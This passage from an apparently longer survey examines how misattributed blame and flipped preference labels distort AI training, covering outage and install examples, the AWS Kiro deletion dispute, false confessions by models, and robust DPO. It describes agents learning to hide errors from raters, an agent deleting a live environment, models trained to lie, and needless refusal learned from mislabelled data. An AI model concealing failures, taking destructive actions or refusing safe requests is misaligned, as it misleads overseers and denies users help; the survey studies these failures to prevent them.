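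Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the policy learns to hide bad luck and to make sacrifices to reveal good luck, though it controls neither kind of luck. All these results are proofs about small invented environments, without real raters or trained models. They assume that the rater reasons consistently, an assumption that Lang and colleagues call optimistic.

### An illustration: the outage message

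Suppose an agent should lose 1 point for every error it causes. The rater can see an error message but not where the error came from, and knows from experience that the agent is at fault in 70% of such cases. The rater therefore deducts 0.7 points for every error message.

Over 100 messages, the total charge is 70 points, which is correct only because two mistakes cancel out. The agent is charged 21 points for 30 outside outages it did not cause, and it avoids 21 points for its own 70 errors.

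An agent that reports an outside outage loses 0.7 on average. Suppose that when no message appears, the rater suspects the agent of concealing an error 5% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.05. Hiding the message then saves the agent 0.65, so it learns to hide outages. It learns to hide its own errors for the same reason. A better estimate of the agent's share of the blame would not help, because the 70% estimate is already accurate.

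If the agent could not hide messages, the charge would do much less damage. An outage would bring a charge of 0.7 whatever the agent did next, so the charge would act as an unintended baseline and cancel out. The agent might still learn to avoid tasks that depend on unreliable servers, much as the security robot learned to stay away from alarms.

### Recovering the true reward

Lang and colleagues propose that the developer model what the rater believes. If the developer knows $B$, they can infer $\hat G$ for every observation, up to a constant, from enough comparisons. Those scores identify $G$ only if no other $G$ could have produced them.

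Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of each attempt. The comparisons determine $G$, up to a constant, exactly when

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

In words, any change to the state rewards that alters some attempt's return must also alter at least one of the rater's expected scores.

The outage example fails this test. Let $a$ be the value of an error the agent caused and $b$ the value of an outside outage, both measured against an attempt without errors. The ratings reveal only that

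$$0.7a + 0.3b = -0.7.$$

The intended values, $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, fit this equation. So do $a = b = -0.7$, which would mean that the rater objects to outages as much as to the agent's own errors. More ratings of the same kind can't distinguish the two pairs of values.

Ratings from a different setting could determine $a$ and $b$. Suppose the agent also uses a less reliable server, and the rater knows that only 40% of the errors there are the agent's fault. The penalty there is 0.4, which adds the equation $0.4a + 0.6b = -0.4$, and only $a = -1$, $b = 0$ satisfies both equations. This requires the developer to know both percentages and the rater to know which server produced the message.

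The NumPy example passes the test for a similar reason. Unambiguous logs determine the value of stopping after Python, and the ambiguous log's score then determines the value of a quiet success. The CUDA example fails because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two values. A learning algorithm could then assign a very high value to success with the messages discarded, and the agent would again learn to hide failures.

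When recovery is possible, small errors in the developer's model of the rater lead to only small errors in the inferred return. But Lang and colleagues leave open how to find out what real raters believe.

### Employees who blame the chatbot

The raters in this model honestly report their best guess about what caused the harm. An employee whose own work might have caused the harm may have a reason to answer dishonestly, especially if the other possible cause is a machine that cannot object.

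Chen, Yang and Fu (2025), in *AI as A Scapegoat*, study this in customer service, using data from a Chinese company whose employees work alongside a chatbot on Taobao, an online marketplace. According to Business Fundas, the company makes smart bathroom fittings, and the chatbot takes over a conversation if the employee doesn't reply within two seconds. If a customer was given the wrong delivery date, for instance, the employee can apologise for the automated system's mistake.

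The data cover three months of 2024. The researchers used a language model to find conversations in which something had gone wrong and the employee blamed the chatbot. Three postgraduate students checked 200 randomly chosen conversations, and Business Fundas reports that the model's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. The researchers also measured the emotional tone of the customer's messages and whether the customer bought anything within two days.

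Employees who blame the chatbot may also differ in other ways that affect customers. The researchers therefore use short-term fluctuations in how often each employee blames the chatbot as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should affect the outcome only through the behaviour they are studying.

Chen, Yang and Fu's short paper describes work in progress, so it has predictions but no results yet. They expect customers to feel better about an employee who blames the chatbot but to become less likely to buy from the company. If so, a company that rewards employees for customer satisfaction would also reward them for blaming the machine. The labels record that an employee blamed the chatbot, not whether the blame was false, and chatbots do give out wrong delivery dates. The study will therefore estimate how blame affects customers, but measuring how often the blame is false would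 require a separate check of who made each mistake.

### Do people blame robots more than humans?

Experiments can hold the facts fixed and change only who did the harm. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave each of 513 American participants one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Whether harm occurs depends only on the weather. In a dry season many people fall seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertiliser washes away and nobody does.

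Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7. What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on the ratings. The type of agent had a small effect, which went against the idea that people readily blame machines. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not Jarvis had known about the pollution.

They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*. The evidence is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Each version had only about 43 participants, and the study made many comparisons. Stuart and Kneer also cite earlier experiments by Malle and colleagues, in which people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but say they cannot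 confirm this finding from their results.

One of their several hypotheses is that people look for a human who is really responsible when a robot does real harm, but that when there is no harm, they don't need to find one and blame the robot as freely as they would a person.

If the effect is real, it matters for any system that learns from blame. Suppose people give a robot 5 points of blame for a risky act that turns out well and 4 for one that does harm. An act with a 10% chance of harm then receives 4.9 points on average, and one with a 90% chance receives 4.1. A robot trained to avoid blame would choose the more dangerous act, though it would still prefer a safe act that drew no blame. Stuart and Kneer did not train a robot this way, but they warn that such feedback could teach robots to take greater risks.

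A general dislike of machines might do less damage than expected. If a rater comparing two of a model's responses marks both down equally because a machine wrote them, the deductions cancel. But when the model can choose between acting and leaving the task to a person, the dislike penalises only acting, and the model learns to hand over work it could have done well.

People also blame machines for reasons that have little to do with any particular outcome. *Blame Ascriptions Toward Autonomous Agents*, a 2025 thesis based on 34 interviews, found that people blame autonomous systems for taking control away from humans, confusing their judgement, doing moral harm or eroding their skills. A single blame score could combine these complaints with a verdict on who caused the latest failure.

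### The dispute over Kiro

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows how the label on a real incident can depend on who reports it. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, in their account to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was then interrupted for 13 hours.

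Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

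The two accounts are compatible. If Kiro deleted a live environment and could do so only because the engineer had too much access, the outage required both the deletion and the extra access, so both pass the but-for test. According to the Financial Times' sources, a further condition was that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

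Amazon also argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. That may well be true, but a claim about other possible outages does not show that Kiro's decision made no difference to this one.

The sides even disagree about how many outages there were. The Financial Times claimed that AI tools had caused at least two, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS. The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so part of the dispute may be about which incidents count as outages.

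Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to clear the tool. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them had a reason to blame it. If there was scapegoating, the scapegoat could have been either the tool or the people involved.

If a developer used the incident as a training example and labelled it "user error", the agent would get no penalty for the deletion. That would wrongly excuse the agent if it made the deletion and had enough information to know better. Labelling the incident "AI error" would discourage the agent from deleting live environments, but it would leave out the excessive permissions, which training the agent would not fix.

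The recorded cause of an incident can also change later. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report about four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Internal documents reportedly linked the problems to the company's AI initiatives, until someone quickly deleted that explanation. A developer who labelled the incidents from the final version would record a different cause from one who used the draft.

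None of these sources shows such blame entering a model's training data. Chen, Yang and Fu studied customers' reactions, Stuart and Kneer asked about a fictional robot, and the reports on Amazon describe a public argument. Such blame could plausibly enter the data, for example if a company treated every conversation in which an employee blamed the chatbot as a chatbot failure.

### Is a confession good evidence?

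A developer could also ask the model whether it was at fault. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give reasons to distrust the answer in *Did you lie?*. They asked three ordinary models 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into the models. The table shows how often each model falsely confessed.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
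| Inventing citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Slanting answers to protect animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Giving certain researchers only praise | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Llama also falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests. A smaller Llama model did so on 6, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI did so on none. Rates of false confession therefore vary greatly between models, and one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

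Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Llama 3.3 70B said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues asked similar questions of a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. On the 11 listed questions where the true answer was "yes", it gave that answer three times and denied the behaviour eight times. It also claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had given it.

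A confession is weaker evidence of fault when the false-confession rate is higher. Suppose a model is at fault in 30% of failures and admits 80% of its real faults. If it also confesses to 19% of the failures it did not cause, about Llama's average in the table, 36% of its confessions are false. If it confesses to only 2.5% of those failures, 7% of its confessions are false. These figures are rough guides at best, because Cooney and colleagues asked about general behaviour. A model reviewing the log of a particular failure might be more accurate, or might agree with whoever accuses it.

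Denials are just as hard to check. Cooney and colleagues tested three lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. The detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

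Using confessions to set penalties would also change the confessions. If a model loses reward whenever it admits a fault, training discourages admissions, including true ones. A confession is then in the same position as the outage message. Lang and colleagues' results do not cover this case. They assume that the agent cannot change how its actions produce the rater's observations, but a model can learn to give a different account of the same events.

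### Fuller logs

The most direct remedy is to show raters more of what happened. In the CUDA example, a record of every command and its result would expose hidden failures and clear the agent that stopped. The problem arose because the agent could choose what went into the log, so the record would have to come from a system that the agent cannot edit.

Logs of the agent's own actions may not be enough for a rater to tell an outside outage from the agent's error. The rater also needs to know whether the server was working. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives an example from the team that runs Kiro's servers. A dip in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad software update or a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different log.

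The team uses an AI agent to collect this evidence. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after the alarm, but left open whether the cause was a software bug or a change in capacity. An engineer then had to decide what to do. This is a vendor's description of its own system, so it illustrates the method but does not test whether better logs lead to fairer blame.

The best measurement comes from the work on teams of agents, where Chen, Wang and colleagues' method found the agent at fault more often when it had complete records. Language models read the records in that test. Human raters might benefit more from a full record, or they might not have the patience to read it.

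### Rating after the outcome is known

Developers could also wait until the consequences are clear before asking for a rating, which is often called *hindsight* rating. In Lang and colleagues' model, this amounts to giving the rater another observation. It would solve the problem in the NumPy example, because the user will eventually try to use the library and learn whether the agent installed it. The agent could no longer get a good rating for doing nothing, and it would not need to clutter the log to prove its success.

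Delaying the rating helps when the rater is unsure about the result, but much less when they are unsure about the cause. In the CUDA example, CUDA is missing whether the agent hid a failed installation or honestly stopped, so the user still can't tell which happened unless the failed attempt did visible damage. Similarly, a rater who waits can see that an outage did harm, but not who caused it.

Knowing the outcome can also make judgements of blame less fair. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants blamed an employee or company that did not know about the pollution more in a dry season than in a rainy one, although it had acted the same way in both. They blamed a robot in the same position more in the rainy season. A rater who waits for the outcome may therefore let luck affect the score.

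One way to limit this, which would be easy to try with human raters, is to ask about the decision before revealing the result. Similarly, ECHO's language-model judge is given only the information that was available to the agent at the time.

### Separating harm from cause

A single rating can leave it unclear whether the rater objects to the outcome, the action or the agent. Stuart and Kneer asked separately how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. The type of agent had no significant overall effect on ratings of wrongness (p = 0.758), but it did affect blame. So a developer who wants raters to judge a robot's action by the same standard as a person's would probably do better to ask about wrongness than about blame. However, the effect of the outcome on ratings of wrongness still differed slightly between types of agent.

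Asking separate questions about the Kiro incident would greatly narrow the dispute. Both sides agree that an interruption occurred, and Amazon agrees that the engineer had too much access. The open factual question is whether Kiro deleted the environment, which a log of commands should settle. People could then argue about responsibility without changing the record of what happened.

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether harm occurred, as with the rule that penalised the security robot for harm at any alarm site, including those it skipped. But a rater who sees only the agent's own attempts cannot count harm in the cases it skipped, so the developer also needs to know what caused the harm.

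Raters should also be able to say that they do not know the cause. The developer could then leave the attempt out of training, as iCoder's training program does when its checker reaches no verdict. In the outage example, this would reduce the penalty for reporting an outside outage from 0.7 to zero, so the agent would no longer gain by hiding the message. But leaving out such attempts would also excuse the agent's own errors whenever their cause was unclear, which would give the agent a reason to keep it unclear.

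## Preference labels that are wrong by mistake

A rater who has the full record and no reason to blame the AI system can still record the wrong verdict, an error called a label flip. They may misread a response, lack the knowledge to judge it or click the wrong button.

In an invented example, a user asks which cleaning products they should never mix. One response explains that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, and the other refuses to discuss the subject. A hurried rater, asked to pick the less harmful response, notices the words "toxic gas" and picks the refusal.

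### From the label to the policy

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*. In this model, the probability $P$ that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two rewards:

$$P = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 90% of careful raters would prefer the explanation to the refusal, the correct gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.20.

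The reward model learns by minimising $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for each label that favours A and $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ for each label that favours B. A label for A therefore pushes the gap up with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and a label for B pushes it down with strength $\sigma(\Delta)$. At the correct gap of 2.20, these strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, so one mistaken label offsets nine correct ones. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking, and that these often include mislabelled pairs.

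The mistake also affects other responses. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that, in a linear reward model, flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. If one of those features is a mention of toxic gas, the mistaken label lowers the reward of every response that mentions it.

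The policy then trains on these rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta$ for the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta$ is 0.5. A gap of 2.20 then makes the explanation 81 times as likely as the refusal, so the policy refuses about 1% of the time. Any error in the gap changes these odds exponentially.

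### Uniform and concentrated flips

Suppose first that every label has the same chance $e$ of flipping, the *flip rate*. (This assumption does not describe flips that Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish from random mistakes because someone has chosen them to steer the policy.) The share of labels that favour A is then

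$$q = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e.$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. The reward model fits a gap of $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05, instead of 2.20. The policy in the example now refuses 11% of the time.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $e$ is below one half, $q$ and $P$ are on the same side of one half, so the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. The factor $1-2e$ is Youden's index for a verifier that makes both kinds of error at rate $e$.

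Mistaken labels shrink the reward gap most when the preference is strong. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap for a preference held by 99% of people falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for one held by 60% falls from 0.41 to 0.24. No gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however dangerous the worse response is, so the reward model has difficulty distinguishing a serious harm from a moderate one, though it still ranks both below a harmless answer.

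Rater errors are unlikely to be uniform, because some mistakes are easier to make than others. Suppose 10% of all comparisons are between a safe answer about a dangerous subject and a refusal, and raters get 70% of these wrong but only 5% of the rest. Although the overall flip rate is only 11.5%, $q$ among the safe answers about dangerous subjects is $-0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34$ and the gap is −0.66. The reward model therefore scores the refusal higher, and the policy from the earlier calculation refuses 79% of the time.

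When raters mistakenly label safe answers as harmful, a model can learn *needless refusal*, turning down requests that it could have answered safely. The reward model could also extend the error to new questions with similar wording, such as a pupil's question about poisonous plants. Raters can also make the opposite mistake and label harmful answers as safe. If these mistakes are concentrated in answers that look professional, the policy learns to give harmful answers of that kind.

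### How often raters and models disagree

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collect published rates of disagreement with reference labels and conclude that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy.

| Who or what chose | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | MT-Bench, general questions | 19–37% |
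| AI judges | MT-Bench, general questions | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | just over 41% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

A label that disagrees with the reference label may still be right, because the reference labels may be wrong too. If two people each independently mislabel 18% of pairs, they disagree on about 30%. Some pairs also have no right answer. The high disagreement rates for Meta's data may mean that safety is hard to judge, or that reasonable people have different standards for what is safe.

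Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) got a lower figure in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* by having people re-examine 100 random pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. These reviewers judged 13 labels wrong, 69 right and 18 to be ties. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The check did not cover harm labels, whose error rate may be quite different.

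### Experiments with added flips

Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference comparisons. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so they could set the flip rate exactly. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than those of the same model before preference training.

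Raising the flip rate by 10 points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model slightly worse. The factor $1-2e$ partly explains this pattern, because going from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

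Gao and colleagues also tried errors that fall mostly on pairs of responses of similar quality, and these did about as much damage as flipping labels uniformly at random at the same rate. This result is weak evidence about needless refusal, because none of the errors they tried targeted one kind of response.

Other experiments start from real labels, which already contain mistakes, and add more. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40% of the labels lowered the share of pairs that DPO ranked correctly from 63.63% to 55.23%. Wang and colleagues tested reward models by having each pick the best of 20 responses. With 40% of the labels reversed, the responses that a reward model built on Qwen-3-1.7B picked for dialogue prompts beat the language model's default response only 43.9% of the time, so using the reward model was worse than not using it.

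### A loss that corrects for flips

If the developer knows the flip rate, they can correct the loss much as backward correction adjusts a verifier's rewards, so that the errors cancel on average. Let $L_{\text{given}}$ be the ordinary loss on the label in the dataset and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{given}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}.$$

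To check that it is unbiased, write $L_+$ for the loss on the true label and $L_-$ for the loss on the false one. The dataset contains the true label with probability $1-e$ and the false one with probability $e$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L] = \frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_+ - eL_-\big] + e\big[(1-e)L_- - eL_+\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L_+ = L_+.$$

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to DPO and call the result *robust DPO*. DPO treats the policy's own change from the reference model as the reward, so the gap between responses A and B is

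$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}.$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for a reward model.

An older heuristic, *conservative DPO*, adds the two losses with weights $1-e$ and $e$ instead of subtracting one from the other. The table applies each method to the example with $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$. The middle columns show how strongly one label moves the gap when the gap is at its correct value of 2.20. The last row is a newer loss from Wang and colleagues.

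| Loss | Correct label | Mistaken label | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.10 | −0.90 | 1.05 |
| Conservative | −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.59 |
| Corrected (robust DPO) | +0.43 | −1.23 | 2.20 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | +0.07 | −0.21 | 2.20 |

The conservative loss makes the shrinkage worse. The corrected loss restores the right gap by strengthening every label, including the mistaken one. The safe explanation about bleach is therefore wrongly penalised even more heavily than before, and correct labels on similar pairs must offset this.

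Under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. Their proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. Large neural networks carry an extra risk. The corrected loss keeps pushing the model towards the recorded label even after the model has fitted it, so a flexible enough network could memorise the mistakes if each pair appears only once.

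### When the flip rate is wrong or uneven

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so developers have to guess it or tune it. If they assume a rate of $\hat e$, the corrected loss fits a preference probability of

$$\hat P = \frac{q - \hat e}{1 - 2\hat e}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.74 and the right answer is 0.9. Assuming that 10% of labels are flipped gives 0.8 and a gap of 1.39, which is still too small. Assuming 25% gives 0.98 and a gap of 3.89. At 26% or more, the formula gives a probability of 1 or higher, which no finite gap can match, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. An estimate that is a few points too high can therefore do more damage than one that is much too low.

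Label errors are worse when they are unevenly distributed. In the dataset with safe answers about dangerous subjects, a developer might correctly estimate the overall flip rate at 11.5% and apply it to every pair. Most pairs have a flip rate of 5%, so this exaggerates their gap from 2.20 to 3.39. For the safe answers about dangerous subjects, the gap moves from −0.66 to −0.88. The correction strengthens the preference for needless refusal because it amplifies whatever the majority of labels favour. Only a separate flip rate for that category would fix this, and estimating one requires correct labels for a sample of such answers.

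### Robust DPO and its successors

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on writing film reviews with a positive tone, using an existing classifier's score as the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 comparisons and reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they used the same correction to train a separate reward model, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.94.

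This test matched the theory's assumptions exactly, since the flips were uniform and their rate was known. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also gives its robust DPO baseline the true rate. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true rate is unknown, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values and found 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

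Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that they describe as less sensitive to the estimate. With $a = \hat e/(1-\hat e)$, it is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}.$$

Multiplying the fraction by $1-\hat e$ gives $(1-\hat e)\sigma(\Delta) + \hat e\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, the probability of seeing the recorded label when raters make mistakes at rate $\hat e$. So apart from a constant, this is a loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down and set aside as biased. Its average value is biased, but with unlimited data and the right flip rate, its minimum is still at the correct gap. Its practical advantage is that a label has less effect as the model grows more confident that the label is wrong, as the last row of the table on losses shows.

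Wang and colleagues compared several methods on dialogue and summaries. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-5, for Llama-3.2-3B after preference training against the same model before it, at three rates of added flipped labels.

| Method | Dialogue: 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
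| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Robust DPO performs well, but the newer loss usually beats it by a small margin. Dr. DPO, the method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does best on summaries with the most flips. Some of these gains may come from preventing the policy from fitting any label too closely, rather than from correcting for flips. IPO, which uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap and doesn't estimate the flip rate, scores 14 points above DPO on summaries without added flips.

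The corrected loss did less for reward models. Averaged over the same six settings, it scored 75.7 with Llama-3.2-3B, against 75.5 for the ordinary loss. On a third dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 63.6, below the ordinary loss's 68.9. Wang and colleagues' loss scored 79.4 in the first comparison and 72.5 in the second.

Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with their loss, and that a single high estimate works even when the rate varies between examples. Both results require every true flip rate to be below one half, so they don't apply to the safe answers about dangerous subjects. They also assume that every comparison has one right answer. If 10% of careful raters really do prefer the refusal, assuming 30% flips instead of 20% drives the gap towards infinity, as it did with the old loss, and the policy learns to treat a majority opinion as unanimous.

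### Mistakes and minority views

A developer could instead try to find the wrong labels and remove them. The difficulty is that a mistake and an unusual opinion look the same in the data. Suppose 100 raters compare the explanation about bleach with the refusal. Ninety prefer the explanation and ten prefer the refusal, perhaps because they have small children. If a fifth of each group records the wrong choice, the labels are as follows:

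| | Recorded for the explanation | Recorded for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the explanation | 72 | 18 |
| Prefers the refusal | 2 | 8 |

A detector that removes every label that disagrees with the majority catches 18 of the 20 mistakes. It also discards all eight correctly recorded minority views, so the remaining labels are unanimous. The corrected loss recovers the split of 90 to 10 without identifying which labels are wrong. It would also help if the 26 people who chose the refusal looked again at their choice. If they still make mistakes a fifth of the time, about 14 of the 18 mistaken labels would be corrected and about six of the eight minority views would remain.

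Majority-based detection fails when most raters make the same mistake. For safe answers about dangerous subjects, it would remove the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

### Disagreement and confidence

One cheap way to look for wrong labels is to have a language model pick the better response and flag the label if it picks the other one. On Anthropic's data, this would flag at least about 28% of the labels, while Min and colleagues rechecked a different sample and found only 13% wrong. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than half of the flagged labels would be wrong, even if the model caught every wrong label. Deleting every flagged label from Meta's helpfulness and safety data would remove about two fifths of it.

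Gao and colleagues instead filtered pairs by confidence, keeping only those where a reward model's confidence about which response was better reached a threshold, regardless of the label. An 80% threshold removed more than half of the pairs but consistently improved the policy when the errors fell mostly on close calls. It did not help when every label was equally likely to be flipped, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors. They calculated confidence with the same reward model that defined the true preferences, an advantage no developer would have. People are also most likely to disagree for good reasons on close calls, so this filter probably discards many minority views.

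### Influence functions and relabelling

An *influence function* estimates how much a single training example affects a model's performance on a separate set of trusted examples. For a comparison $d$, it is

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d),$$

where $\nabla\ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on that comparison, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the trusted set, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

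The matrix $H$ is far too large to invert for a language model, so Min and colleagues use an approximation and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons after reversing some labels to favour longer or more flattering responses. The method ranked a reversed label as more suspect than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other scoring methods were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

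They then applied it to the original labels, and people rechecked the 100 most suspect pairs, judging 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. The random sample had only 13 wrong labels, so the method is much better at finding mistakes, but it is less clear what a developer should do with the flagged pairs. Deleting all 100 removes 47 mistakes and 38 good labels. Reversing all 100 corrects the 47 mistakes but introduces 38 new ones, a net reduction of only nine. Having a person recheck each pair keeps the good labels but requires 100 more judgements. If 13% of the 15,000 labels are wrong, there are about 1,950 mistakes, and these 100 pairs contain about 2% of them.

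Min and colleagues report that reversing suspect labels made the reward model more accurate on the trusted sets. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because they had used the same sets to choose which labels to reverse. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also calls the approach promising for filtering preference data, but tests it on only one small dataset because of the computation required.

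What counts as a mistake depends on the trusted set. To find raters with a bias towards length, Min and colleagues used a set in which the better response was always concise. A rater who honestly valued the extra detail would also look suspect. The 38 labels that people judged right may include some from such raters, but the recheck did not cover why each rater had made the choice.

The same problem arises when influence scores are used to guide raters instead of to remove their labels. In a simulation, Min and colleagues adjusted how a non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity, to bring the resulting labels closer to an expert's. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. They counted every difference from the expert as an error, although two people can reasonably disagree about how much brevity matters.

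Influence functions do have an advantage over majority-based detection in finding labels that favour needless refusal. A trusted set can include correctly labelled safe answers about dangerous subjects, and the method should flag comparisons that train the model to refuse them, even if most raters made the same mistake. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 trusted examples were enough to detect biased labels if they resembled the training data. When the trusted examples came from a different dataset, the method did little better than guessing.

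## Preference labels falsified on purpose

A falsified label looks the same in the dataset as a mistaken one, but someone chose where to put it. Mistakes spread evenly across the data only shrink the reward gaps between responses, while a falsifier can place false labels so that they all push the policy in the same direction.

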